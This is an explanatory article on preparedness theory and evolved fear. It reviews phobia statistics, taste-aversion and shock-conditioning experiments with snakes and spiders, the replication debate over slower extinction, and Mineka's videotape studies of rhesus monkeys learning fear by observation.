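# Prepared Fears: Is Evolved Caution Specific to Old Hazards or General?

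## Preparedness theory and the two accounts of evolved caution

Preparedness theory is a psychological explanation of why people and other animals learn to fear some things more readily than others. The American psychologist Martin Seligman set it out in two papers, in 1970 and 1971. He argued that natural selection favoured animals that learned quickly about the dangers around them, and that people therefore easily come to fear ancestral threats, which are dangers that recurred over evolutionary time, such as snakes, spiders and heights. In his view, they seldom develop comparable fears of modern threats such as guns, cars and electrical outlets, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped a specific response to them.

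Preparedness theory starts from a pattern in phobias. A specific phobia is a marked, lasting fear of an object or situation, out of proportion to the danger it poses. In the largest cross-national survey, with 124,902 respondents in 25 countries, 3.8% had had a phobia of animals at some time in their lives and 2.8% a phobia of high places, as Veale, Beeson and Papageorgiou report in *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* (2025). The same article gives a US figure of 0.7% for phobia of bus, car or train travel. Spider phobia alone affects 2.7–6.1% of people, according to *Specificity of spiders among fear- and disgust-eliciting arthropods*, although only about 0.5% of spider species pose a real danger.

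Cars and guns kill far more Americans than snakes do. Venomous snakes bite an estimated 7,000–8,000 people a year in the United States and kill about five, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). Guns killed 44,447 Americans in 2024, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Gun Suicides Hit Record High, Even As Firearm Deaths Decline Overall* (2026). Of those deaths, 27,593 were suicides and 15,364 were homicides. The homicides are a fairer comparison with snakebite deaths, which they outnumber by about three thousand to one.

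Part of this contrast is an artefact. Death totals depend on exposure, and few Americans ever come near a rattlesnake. Snakes remain a serious hazard elsewhere, killing between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year worldwide, according to World Health Organization figures cited in WorldAtlas' *How Many People Die Due To Snakebites In The US?*. For comparison, WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. Diagnosis also affects the contrast. Because a phobia is by definition excessive, a clinician may consider a strong fear of loaded guns reasonable and so leave it out of the phobia statistics.

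Phobias are also not limited to ancestral hazards. Veale and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,017 phobia patients in London and found that the most common phobia was of vomiting. Among the adults, 112 feared flying, 93 needles, 80 spiders and 59 heights. A defender of the theory can reply that an aeroplane combines height with confinement and that a needle pierces the skin. That may be right, but explanations this flexible can make almost any phobia count as ancestral after the fact.

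One way to limit the latitude is to have raters make the judgement. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) reviews three studies that did this, with 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland. Raters scored the content of each phobia from 1 (unlikely ever to have endangered people before technology) to 5 (probably dangerous to them under most circumstances), and most phobias scored 4 or 5. A fourth group of researchers asked students and biologists to rate the survival relevance of a list of items, and came to somewhat different conclusions. Raters presumably know which things people commonly fear, so their scores may partly reflect that knowledge. The clustering of phobias is enough evidence to motivate the theory, but testing it requires experiments on learning.

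### Fear conditioning and extinction

Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, pooled several studies that used the same basic procedure. A participant watches a screen where two shapes, such as a circle and a square, appear for six seconds at a time. Each shape first appears four times without a shock. Each then appears eight more times, and every showing of the circle ends with a brief electric shock to the forearm, at a strength the participant has called unpleasant but not painful. Electrodes on the opposite hand record the skin conductance response, a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, as a measure of arousal.

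The 594 participants, about half of whom saw neutral faces instead of shapes, responded alike to both cues the first two times each appeared. From the third showing on, they responded more to the cue that came with the shock. This is fear conditioning, which means learning to fear a cue because something unpleasant has followed it. Textbooks call the circle the conditioned stimulus and the shock the unconditioned stimulus. In the last phase, both cues appeared eight more times without any shock. After the first two of these showings, the difference in responses shrank sharply but did not quite vanish, a decline called extinction.

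The procedure doesn't seem to depend on the cue being a circle, and for much of the twentieth century learning theorists assumed that it didn't. Burgos (2015) calls this the generality assumption, the idea that the laws of learning hold across all stimuli, responses, rewards and species. The part that matters for fear is called equipotentiality, the principle that any cue can become linked to any outcome equally well. A psychologist who believed this could study rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys and expect the findings to apply everywhere.

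### The bright, noisy, sweet water

The experiment that did most to discredit this assumption grew out of work on radiation. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that John Garcia and his colleagues were looking for biological effects of low doses and found very few, except that rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The bottles in the chamber were plastic and those at home were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had come to associate with feeling ill.

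In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested two kinds of cue with two kinds of harm. Each time a rat licked a spout, it tasted water flavoured with saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats were then made ill by radiation or an injection of lithium, and others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, Garcia and Koelling tested each cue alone. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

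The experiment is persuasive because the ill rats and the shocked rats avoided different cues. If taste were just the more noticeable cue, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were just the more powerful punishment, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Even together, these hypotheses do not predict the reversal. The remaining explanation is that learning depends on the fit between cue and outcome. This is called a selective association, a pairing that animals learn more readily than other pairings for reasons beyond how noticeable the cue or the outcome is.

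Several journals turned the paper down. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers wanted fewer treatments and others more, and that one objected that he and Koelling did not know how X-rays worked as a punishment. A better objection, raised later, was that the experiment had no control groups, so the harm itself might have changed what the rats noticed. Shock might have made them jumpy about lights and noises in general, and illness might have made them wary of tastes in general. In that case the rats need not have learned any particular link between a cue and the harm.

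Domjan and his student Van Miller found such an effect. Rats that had just been shocked avoided a light or a noise, whichever was new to them, and rats made ill half an hour earlier drank less of a new flavour. This wariness was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after a lithium injection. To rule it out as the explanation, Miller and Domjan gave each rat a single pairing of one cue with one harm, and a day later the other harm with no cue, so that every conditioned animal had suffered both. Several days later, rats almost completely refused the taste that had preceded illness and the light that had preceded shock. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

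The selective association survived the better controls, so equipotentiality is false. But rats also have a more general kind of caution, because one that has just been hurt becomes temporarily warier of unfamiliar things. The selective association is itself broad. It links tastes to sickness, and sights and sounds to externally caused pain, which is much less specific than a built-in expectation about one kind of predator.

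### Seligman's continuum and the four properties of phobias

Seligman (1980) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that his interest in the problem began with a meal in 1966. He ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, vomited about six hours later, and found the sauce foul from then on. This was odd by the standards of laboratory conditioning. The aversion formed despite the long delay, and only the sauce became unpleasant, not the steak or the white plates. It had lasted thirteen years at the time of writing, and it persisted after he learned that stomach flu was going around and that the sauce had not made him sick.

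His 1970 review placed such cases on a continuum. At one end are prepared associations, which an animal learns very easily. Unprepared associations, the kind usually trained in laboratories, lie in the middle, and contraprepared ones, which an animal learns with great difficulty or never, lie at the other end. The same cue can be prepared for one outcome and contraprepared for another. Rats, for example, are prepared to connect tastes with illness but contraprepared to connect them with shock. Pairings of actions and rewards vary in the same way. Pigeons start pecking a lit key even when pecking has no effect on the arrival of grain, whereas cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food.

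The continuum describes how easily learning happens, and learning can be easy for reasons other than natural selection. An adult who quickly learns to fear a snake picture may have heard about snakes since childhood. Showing that an easily learned fear evolved requires further evidence, such as results from animals or infants without that history.

In 1971 Seligman applied the idea to phobias. Seligman (2016), in *Phobias and Preparedness*, a reprint of that article, begins from the ways in which phobias differ from fears conditioned in the laboratory, and treats them as cases of highly prepared learning with four properties:

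- People can acquire them in one trial, where laboratory conditioning often takes several.
- They resist extinction, where laboratory fears fade quickly once the shocks stop.
- They are selective, attaching to a limited and non-arbitrary set of objects.
- They are probably "noncognitive", so that knowing the object to be harmless does little to remove the fear.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. A fear could be easy to acquire yet fade at the normal rate, or attach selectively to snakes yet vanish when an experimenter announces that no more shocks will come. *Slithering snakes, angry men and out-group members* (Mallan, Lipp and Cochrane, 2013) still organised its review around the four properties some forty years later. Seligman himself counted his 1970 paper a failure. He had hoped that researchers would look for differences in learning between species and habitats,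 but most of them cited the paper and went on looking for similarities.

### Fear, attention and avoidance

Much confusion in this literature comes from treating prepared and innate fears as the same thing. A prepared fear is one that evolution has made easy to learn or hard to unlearn, and it may still need some experience to bring it out. An innate fear appears without any relevant learning. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, a study of infants, distinguishes the two and notes that innate fears of snakes and spiders might fade in most children through safe encounters, leaving phobias only in a minority. Not fearing snakes as an adult therefore does not prove that a person never feared them.

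Noticing an animal quickly is different from fearing it. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes an experiment in which 53% of participants noticed, located and identified a spider that appeared unexpectedly, compared with 10% for a housefly. This difference doesn't show whether the participants were afraid, since birdwatchers also spot hawks quickly without dreading them. Avoidance doesn't establish fear either, since people calmly step around puddles. A claim about evolved fear requires evidence of fear, and claiming that the fear is prepared also requires evidence about how animals learn or unlearn it.

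### Narrow priors and general uncertainty aversion

On one account, evolved caution consists of narrow priors, which are built-in expectations that particular classes of things, such as snakes or sheer drops, are dangerous. Ohman and Mineka gave the best-known version, in which a dedicated "fear module" in the brain responds preferentially to ancestral threats. The second account is general uncertainty aversion, a tendency to avoid anything whose consequences are poorly known. On this account, people fear snakes because they are unfamiliar and hard to predict, and evolution need not have supplied anything specific to snakes.

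Some evidence points towards the general account. In *Understanding animal fears*, perceived unpredictability accounted for 98% of the variance in how fear was distributed across animals, and perceived uncontrollability accounted for 94%. But these are correlations between judgements, and people may call spiders unpredictable because they already fear them.

The two accounts differ most clearly over three kinds of encounter. "Novelty" here means being new to the individual, so a modern threat is not necessarily novel. A car, for example, is new to the human species but familiar to a ten-year-old.

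| Encounter | Narrow priors predict | General uncertainty aversion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral threat | Fear comes easily and fades slowly, even when the animal or person has had as much safe experience of it as of other things | Caution while the consequences are unclear, no greater than for an equally unfamiliar and unpredictable object, and fading with safe experience |
| Harmless novelty | No special caution, unless the object resembles an ancestral threat | Hesitation at first, which fades as the object proves safe |
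| Dangerous novelty | No protection before the first harm, and slower or less durable learning after it | Caution from the first encounter, which weakens if harm is rare and the object becomes familiar |

On the narrow account, people can still learn to fear new hazards. Ohman and Mineka accept that people can come to fear arbitrary cues, though such fears are harder to acquire or less resistant to extinction. However, specific caution gives little protection from a new hazard before anyone has been hurt. General aversion covers that period, but it also wastes caution on everything new and harmless, which biologists study as neophobia.

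The puzzle about snakes and cars is a poor test of the two accounts. City dwellers see cars every day, mostly without injury, and hardly ever see a snake, so both accounts predict that they will fear snakes more. To separate the accounts, an experimenter has to hold familiarity constant and vary only the evolutionary history of the cue, or use subjects who have never encountered either object. Both accounts can also be true of the same animal. A monkey might have a specific readiness to fear snakes and a general reluctance to touch strange objects, in which case the question is how much each contributes to its caution in a given situation.

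## Conditioning people to fear snakes and spiders

In the mid-1970s the Swedish psychologist Arne Ohman and his colleagues began testing preparedness theory experimentally. They used the standard fear-conditioning procedure, pairing images with electric shocks and measuring skin conductance, but showed photographs instead of circles and squares. Some volunteers saw snakes or spiders, and others saw flowers, mushrooms or houses. None of the volunteers was especially afraid of snakes or spiders. If Seligman was right, a learned response to a snake should form more easily than one to a flower, or take longer to extinguish.

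### The comparison that tests preparedness

A stronger response to snakes than to flowers is not enough to show conditioning, because a nervous volunteer may sweat more at the sight of a snake without having learned anything about it in the experiment. In preliminary work, Ohman's group found that snake pictures sometimes produced larger skin conductance responses before any conditioning, and that the threat of shock sharply increased the difference.

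Ohman and Mineka write in their review that the group's first solution was to use separate control groups. In a 1975 experiment, some participants received a shock at the end of an eight-second picture, some received pictures and shocks at unrelated times, and some saw only the pictures. All of them then saw the picture ten more times without shock. Participants who had received even one shock with a snake picture kept responding more than both control groups. Five pairings of a shock with a house picture had no such lasting effect.

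Most later studies use a design that the group introduced in 1976. Each participant sees two pictures of the same kind, only one of which is paired with a shock. For one person these might be a snake with shocks and a spider without, and for another a flower with shocks and a mushroom without. The response to the safe picture shows how much a person reacts to pictures of that kind when shocks are possible. Subtracting it from the response to the picture paired with shocks should leave the part due to learning. Preparedness theory predicts that this difference will be larger, or last longer, for snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures.

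Edwin Cook and colleagues published six such experiments in 1986. The figures below, from their results, are the probabilities that a picture produced a skin conductance response during extinction, among participants whose unpleasant event had been either a shock or a loud noise combined with a vibration.

| Pictures | Earlier followed by the unpleasant event | Never followed by it | Difference |
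|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and spiders | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Neutral pictures | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The animals produced more responses in both conditions, but this could happen without any special learning. The test of preparedness is whether the difference of 0.07 is reliably larger than the difference of 0.02. Detecting such a difference between differences, called an interaction, takes many more participants than detecting a simple difference.

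Ohman's group reported three experiments with this design in *The premise of equipotentiality in human classical conditioning* (1976). In the first, responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to flowers and mushrooms. A third group saw circles or triangles, and their responses fell in between. Geometric shapes have no evolutionary history as dangers, so part of the gap between animals and plants may arise because flowers and mushrooms make unusually poor danger signals.

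The experiments did not show faster learning about animals. Participants learned so quickly about both kinds of picture that any difference may have been hidden, as Ohman and Mineka suggest.

In the third experiment, some participants heard a tone instead of receiving a shock and had to react to it as fast as they could. For them, the advantage for snakes and spiders disappeared. In a follow-up two years later it reversed, and responses to flowers and mushrooms persisted more early in extinction when these had signalled the reaction-time task. This resembles the crossover that Garcia and Koelling found in rats, and it counts against the idea that snakes are just more noticeable. Vincent LoLordo and Anastasia Droungas objected that participants had shown hardly any learning about the reaction-time signal in the first place. Ohman and Mineka replied that eight trials were probably too few for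 the learning to show, and that a difference during extinction must come from something learned earlier.

Cook's experiments suggested that the association might be narrower still. Pictures of snakes and spiders had no advantage over neutral pictures when the unpleasant event was only a loud noise, but they had one when the researchers added a vibration or used a shock. Ohman and Mineka inferred that people may be prepared to link small animals with injury to the skin, rather than with unpleasantness in general. However, other laboratories have sometimes found the effect with noise alone.

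Skin conductance is an imperfect measure of fear because it also rises with attention and interest. Heart rate is more informative because it usually rises during defence and falls during attention. In Cook's data, participants' hearts sped up at snakes and spiders that signalled something unpleasant, but slowed down at neutral pictures that signalled something unpleasant, so the two groups may have learned different kinds of response.

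### The fear module

In 2001 Ohman and Mineka built these findings into their theory of a fear module with four properties. The module is selective, responding most readily to ancestral threats. It is automatic, starting after very little analysis of what a person has seen, and sometimes without awareness. It is encapsulated, meaning conscious thought can do little to stop it once it has started. And it depends on a dedicated circuit centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe.

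Ohman and Mineka compare these properties to the signs a doctor uses in diagnosis. None of them alone shows that fear learning is an evolved adaptation. A skilled driver, for instance, brakes automatically because of practice. Finding all four properties would make a better case.

The main evidence that these fear responses are automatic comes from masking experiments. Ohman and Joaquim Soares showed pictures for 30 milliseconds and immediately replaced each one with a scrambled image, so people could only guess what they had seen. In two experiments, participants first learned which of two kinds of clearly visible pictures came with shocks, then saw masked versions during extinction, when the shocks had stopped. Participants who had seen snakes and spiders still responded more to the animal that had come with shocks than to the other. Those who had seen flowers and mushrooms showed no difference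 once the pictures were masked.

Encapsulation is harder to establish. In ordinary fear conditioning, telling people that the shock will now follow the other picture rapidly reverses their bodily responses. If fear of snakes depends on an encapsulated module, responses to snakes should change more slowly after the same instruction. The proposal therefore requires evidence that these responses persist after people stop expecting a shock. Whether they do became a central issue in the debate over expectancy.

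The proposed circuit is the most disputed part of the module theory. Ohman and Mineka cited evidence that information about emotional faces can reach the amygdala through the midbrain and thalamus, bypassing the slower visual cortex. Neuroscientists have since disputed whether this shortcut is the exclusive or even the main route in people, because visual information also reaches the amygdala through several cortical pathways. Many brain-imaging studies have also failed to find amygdala activity in response to a learned threat. Some researchers attribute this to the difficulty of scanning deep structures, while others doubt that findings from rats apply so directly to people. If the shortcut is not the exclusive route, the module theory would suffer more than preparedness theory, because people could still learn selectively about snakes through the cortex.

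### Replication and the size of the effect

The snake and spider findings soon gained a reputation for being hard to replicate. Ohman and Mineka thought most of the failures were unconvincing. In one, participants had barely learned a response to either kind of picture, so there was little to extinguish. Other researchers had changed the procedure, in one case leaving out the unpleasant event.

In 2018 Åhs and colleagues systematically reviewed 23 papers, covering 32 experiments and 1,887 participants, on whether conditioned responses to snakes and spiders extinguish more slowly than other conditioned responses. Ten of the experiments supported this prediction and 22 did not. The reviewers concluded that preparedness theory does not explain the origin of specific phobias, and they suspected that publication bias explained the early positive results.

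However, Del Giudice pointed out in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results can mislead. If each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a small but real effect, about seven in ten will miss it, and most published results will be negative. The reviewers knew of this weakness but could not do a proper meta-analysis because the original papers lacked the necessary statistics and the raw data were gone.

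Del Giudice worked instead from the test statistics that the papers did report. After correcting some entries and treating Cook's six experiments as a single test, he counted 11 significant results out of 26. He then examined the p-curve, the distribution of the significant p-values. If there were no effect, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect produces more of them close to zero, which is the pattern he found. Because the method uses only significant results, unpublished failures do not distort it. He concluded that selective reporting could not fully explain the positive findings.

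But the effect seems to be small. Del Giudice estimated its size as 0.035, so the interaction accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in responses. Without the studies from Ohman's group, the estimate fell to 0.012. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a study would need between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how strongly each person's responses to the two pictures correlate. The median study had 54 participants, which gives it a 27–54% chance of detecting the effect.

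Even 0.012 may be too high. In Del Giudice's list, all eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 were significant, compared with only three of the 18 from 1986 onwards. If each later test had a 27–54% chance of a significant result, about five to ten of them should have been significant. Del Giudice warns that his estimates are probably too high, because most of the available figures come from significant tests.

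His list also helps explain why Ohman and Mineka considered the literature fairly consistent while Åhs and colleagues saw mostly failure. Ohman and Mineka count Cook's experiments as support because the difference of 0.07 for animals was statistically reliable and the difference of 0.02 for neutral pictures was not. But that does not show that the two differences differ from each other. When Cook's group compared them across all 292 participants, the largest data set in the review, the result was far from significant, with an estimated effect of 0.001. The next largest data set, with 163 participants, showed a reliable effect of 0.054.

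Del Giudice concluded that the data tentatively support slower extinction of conditioned fear for snakes and spiders, but that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias. He called for large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data, but nobody appears to have published one since.

Results on the speed of learning are also mixed. In *Faster acquisition of conditioned fear to fear-relevant than to nonfear-relevant conditional stimuli*, participants saw two pairs of animals: a snake and a spider, and a fish and a bird. One animal in each pair came with a shock half the time. Early in training, participants distinguished the shocked animal from the safe one only in the snake and spider pair. Fish and birds are a better comparison than flowers because they show that the advantage does not extend to animals in general. But Lipp, Cronin and colleagues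 (2015), in *Enhanced sensitization to animal, interpersonal, and intergroup fear-relevant stimuli*, gave participants a single pairing and found that they learned no better with fear-relevant pictures. That conflicts with Ohman's 1975 result and with Seligman's claim that one trial can be enough.

### Expectancy bias

Adults come to these experiments already believing that snakes are dangerous. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, argued that this belief may be enough to explain the results. On his account, people expect something unpleasant to follow a snake, which helps them learn the association and keeps it going after the shocks stop. How strongly they expect it depends on how dangerous the cue seems, how much it resembles the unpleasant event, and how afraid of it they already are. Culture and personal experience can shape all three.

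Davey and Dixon, in *The expectancy bias model of selective associations*, tested this in a simulated conditioning procedure. For both ancestral and modern threats, ratings of danger, similarity and prior fear all predicted how strongly participants expected the unpleasant outcome. These are correlations, though, and evolution could have influenced how dangerous a snake seems.

A related experiment by Andrew Tomarken, Mineka and Michael Cook measured people's beliefs about the pairings directly. Participants watched 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. Afterwards, people who already feared the animals greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed those pictures, but judged the other combinations fairly accurately. People with little fear showed a weaker and less consistent bias. Davey's account predicts that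 the bias should depend on prior fear. Ohman and Mineka interpret the bias as a selective association, and point out that ordinary conditioning to snakes doesn't require people to fear them already.

There is a more direct objection to Davey. If expectation maintains the response, the response should disappear once people stop expecting a shock. Schell (1995), in *Responses conditioned to fear-relevant stimuli survive extinction of the expectancy*, pointed to evidence that responses to fear-relevant pictures continued after the expectation had gone, while responses to other pictures did not. This evidence is also some of the best support for encapsulation, but it depends on measuring expectation well, since someone who reports no longer expecting a shock may still slightly suspect one.

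The two theories can be hard to separate even in principle. *What is the critical evidence favoring expectancy bias theory* (1995), a commentary on Davey's article, complained that he had not specified which findings would support his theory and refute preparedness. Davey accepted that evolved predispositions and expectancy biases might coexist, but thought expectancy explained some findings that preparedness could not.

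### Selective sensitisation

Lasting responses to snakes may also require no special learning. People might already have a tendency to react to snakes that shows only when they feel threatened, an effect called selective sensitisation. The safe picture in Ohman's design was meant to control for this, on the assumption that threat would increase responses to snakes and spiders equally.

Lovibond (1993), in *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, challenged that assumption. During training, participants learn that one animal picture is never paired with a shock, which may calm their reaction to it but not to the picture that is paired with shocks. Their reactions to the two pictures would then differ even if people learn about snakes no faster than about flowers. In two experiments, sensitisation weakened for the safe fear-relevant picture and persisted for the one paired with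 shocks.

Ohman and Mineka can partly answer Lovibond with Cook's figures. People responded noticeably more often to the safe animals than to the safe flowers. They should have responded about equally to both if safety learning had removed the sensitisation, so a good deal of it remained. In an earlier experiment from Ohman's laboratory, highly aroused participants reacted strongly to both the shocked and the safe animal, and hardly distinguished between them. The 1975 experiment is better evidence against Lovibond, because it had no safe picture that could calm participants. Those who received a snake picture and a shock together continued to respond more than those who received them apart. Ohman and Mineka also cite their monkey experiments, in which sensitisation does not seem to explain the results.

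More recently, Lipp and colleagues found that the procedure used to set the strength of the shock was enough to produce sensitisation to snakes and spiders, angry faces and faces of another race. The same study found no advantage in one-trial learning, so sensitisation may account for part of the effect that researchers have attributed to preparedness.

This explanation would not rule out a narrow prior. Evolution might have given people a latent reaction to snakes that emerges under threat, without giving them a special ability to learn about snakes. But culture could produce the same reaction in adults, and experiments with adult volunteers cannot easily distinguish the two causes.

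### Relevance detection

A learned fear response to snakes might also persist because snakes matter to people, whether or not they are threatening. In *Enhanced Pavlovian Aversive Conditioning to Positive Emotional Stimuli*, Stussi, Pourtois and Sander call this relevance detection. They propose that people rapidly judge whether something bears on their needs, goals or well-being, and learn persistent associations with whatever does. The theory makes the odd prediction that a fear response conditioned to a baby's face should be about as persistent as one conditioned to an angry face.

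They tested it in three experiments. The first two used angry, neutral and baby faces, and the third used snakes, erotic images and coloured squares. One picture in each category came with a mild shock on five of its seven showings, and all the pictures then appeared six times without shock. Responses to the threatening pictures, the babies and the erotic images all lasted longer than responses to the neutral pictures.

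*Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) reanalysed these experiments together with a fourth that used happy faces, with 247 participants in total. During extinction, the threatening and positive pictures each had an advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations over the neutral ones, which is usually considered small. The data favoured no difference between threatening and positive pictures by almost 20 to 1.

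Stussi also fitted mathematical models of learning to the responses. The simplest, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats learning as the correction of errors. After each showing, a person's expectation of shock, V, changes as follows:

new V = V + η × (R − V)

Here R is 1 if a shock came and 0 if it did not, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The version that fitted best has two learning rates, one for when R is higher than the person expected and one for when it is lower. It did better than models in which attention to a cue changes with experience, and a model in which people treat extinction as a new situation and leave the old memory intact.

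The second learning rate determines how quickly a response extinguishes. Suppose a person's expectation of shock is 0.8 when the shocks stop. With illustrative learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to about 0.09 and 0.43, respectively, after six safe showings. Stussi found that this second rate was lower for both threatening and positive pictures than for neutral ones, but found no difference in how fast people learned from the shocks. In the model, people learn to expect shocks after snakes and erotic images at the usual speed, but are slow to learn that these pictures have become safe.

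The model describes slow extinction without explaining what causes it. If sensitisation kept a person's responses high, the fit would probably also produce a low learning rate. The evidence on snakes is also limited, because three of the four experiments used faces and the one with snakes had 40 participants, all men. Its neutral pictures were coloured squares, which are duller than snakes or erotic images.

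There is much more research on faces. *Angry and fearful compared to happy or neutral faces as conditional stimuli* (Ney, O'Donohue and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 18 studies. People responded more to angry or fearful faces than to happy or neutral ones at every stage, including before the first shock. Conditioning also differed between the expressions by a small to moderate amount. The difference was clearer against neutral faces than against happy ones, probably because neutral faces are less arousing. This is roughly what relevance detection predicts, and it means an experiment comparing angry faces only with neutral ones will tend to exaggerate the role of threat.

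Findings about fear of faces may not apply to snakes, however. According to *On the resistance to extinction of fear conditioned to angry faces*, fear conditioned to angry faces is more malleable than fear conditioned to snakes and spiders. There is some reason to expect this difference, since an angry face can turn friendly within seconds and people revise their opinions of one another throughout their lives.

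Relevance detection fits neither of the two accounts of evolved caution very well. A baby's face is neither an ancestral threat nor especially unfamiliar or unpredictable. If slow extinction extends to baby faces, finding it with snakes does not by itself show that people innately expect snakes to be dangerous. A better test would compare snakes with harmless pictures that people find equally absorbing, using participants who had never learned what a snake is.

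## How monkeys learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys

Monkeys raised in a laboratory come close to being such participants. The rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin's primate laboratory had never seen a snake or a flower, real or artificial, so earlier experience could not explain a difference in how they learned about the two. Researchers could also let the monkeys become much more frightened than would be ethical with people.

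The research grew out of a 1980 study in which the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten rhesus monkeys reared in the wild with ten reared in the laboratory. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were considerably afraid of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only very mildly, according to the abstract in *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits. An intense fear of snakes is therefore not innate in rhesus monkeys. Mineka suspected that wild monkeys learn it from one another, since few would survive learning it from a cobra attack.

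In 1984 Mineka, Michael Cook (not the Edwin Cook who ran the shock experiments) and two others tested this idea. Laboratory-reared monkeys watched wild-reared "models" behave fearfully near real and toy snakes and calmly near wooden blocks. Most of the observers had shown no fear of snakes beforehand but quickly developed a fear almost as intense as the models'. The fear appeared on three measures and in two test settings. It was just as strong three months later, but the monkeys had seen no snakes during that time, so this is little evidence about extinction. A 1985 follow-up found that monkeys could also learn the fear from models they were not related to or familiar with.

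In 1993 Mineka and Cook looked more closely at how watching produces fear. The more frightened the model was, the more distressed the observers became. Every observer was distressed in the first session, but in later sessions only those who could see the snake continued to show fear. The sight of a terrified monkey thus seems to work like the shock in fear conditioning, except that its effect wears off unless the observer learns what the model fears. One session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes.

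### The edited videotapes

The observers might have learned to fear anything that frightened the model, so these results don't show that snakes are special. Testing this requires models that appear equally afraid of snakes and of harmless objects such as flowers, because observers learn more from a more frightened model. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, solved this problem by editing videotape. They filmed models reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake on the tape so that the same terrified monkey appeared to be reacting to either a small toy snake or silk flowers.

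They had already used the method in an experiment published in 1990. One group of monkeys watched tapes of a model monkey that seemed terrified of toy snakes and calm near flowers, and a second group watched the reverse. After 12 sessions, most of the first group feared snakes but not flowers. Few monkeys in the second group showed any sign of fearing flowers, and 2 of the 13 seemed to have become afraid of snakes, even though their model had been calm near snakes.

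The tapes, which also included scenes with wooden blocks, may simply have confused the second group. The first experiment in the 1989 paper therefore used simpler tapes, on which the model reacted with terror to one kind of object and calmly to the blocks. The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys aged 4 to 11.

The experimenters measured fear by placing an object in an open plastic box in front of the monkey's cage and putting food on a ledge behind it, so the monkey had to reach over the object to eat. The monkeys first practised with wooden blocks until they took the food within ten seconds on 18 of 20 trials in a row. The experimenters then put toy snakes in the box for one group and flowers for the other, for a minute at a time. They timed how long each monkey took to reach for the food and watched for 12 signs of disturbance, such as grimacing, clutching the cage or raising its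 fur. Before training, the monkeys reached over the snakes and flowers about as quickly as over the blocks.

Over the next three to four weeks, each monkey watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions. One of the filmed monkeys had spent about five years in the wild in India. The other was reared in a laboratory and had itself learned to fear snakes by watching. Each tape contained six one-minute scenes of a monkey apparently panicking at snakes or, for the other group, at flowers, for a total of 144 minutes of footage per observer. The observers paid less attention to the later sessions. When the experimenters repeated the test, the monkeys in the snake group took longer to reach over the snakes and showed more disturbance than before. The flower group still reached quickly over the flowers.

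Flowers differ from snakes in many ways, most obviously in not being animals, so Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit in the second experiment. In pilot work, wild-reared monkeys had feared the crocodile but not the rabbit, and laboratory-reared monkeys had feared neither. About ten of the 20 observers saw a model that seemed terrified of the crocodile and calm near the rabbit, and the rest saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile. The second group did not learn to fear either toy, and was less disturbed by the rabbit after training than before.

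The key statistic in both experiments is an interaction, which measures whether training had a larger effect on the monkeys' response to the object the model feared when that object was a reptile, after allowing for changes in their response to the other objects. With samples of this size, the interaction is significant if its F statistic exceeds about 4.4. It explains F / (F + d) of the relevant variation, where d is 20 in the first experiment and 18 in the second.

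| Experiment | Measure | F | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes or flowers, 22 monkeys | Delay in reaching for food | 6.85 | 26% |
| Snakes or flowers, 22 monkeys | Signs of disturbance | 6.52 | 25% |
| Crocodile or rabbit, 20 monkeys | Delay in reaching for food | 11.95 | 40% |
| Crocodile or rabbit, 20 monkeys | Signs of disturbance | 7.62 | 30% |

These effects are far larger than the 3.5% that Del Giudice estimated for human shock conditioning, though like his figure they are probably too high. Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys of the first experiment in a second apparatus but left out the details, partly because some results fell just short of significance. Even so, the monkey results differed in kind from the human ones. People learned to respond to snakes and flowers at similar speeds, and their responses differed, if at all, in how slowly they faded. The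 monkeys became afraid of the reptiles but never of the flowers or the rabbit.

### Snakes and flowers as signals for food

Monkeys could notice the flowers and learn what they signalled, so their difficulty with flowers was specific to learning fear. In another experiment from the 1990 paper, the same videotaped snakes and flowers signalled when monkeys could get food, and the monkeys learned about equally fast from both. The flowers were also brightly coloured and the snakes dull, though what stands out to a person may not stand out to a monkey.

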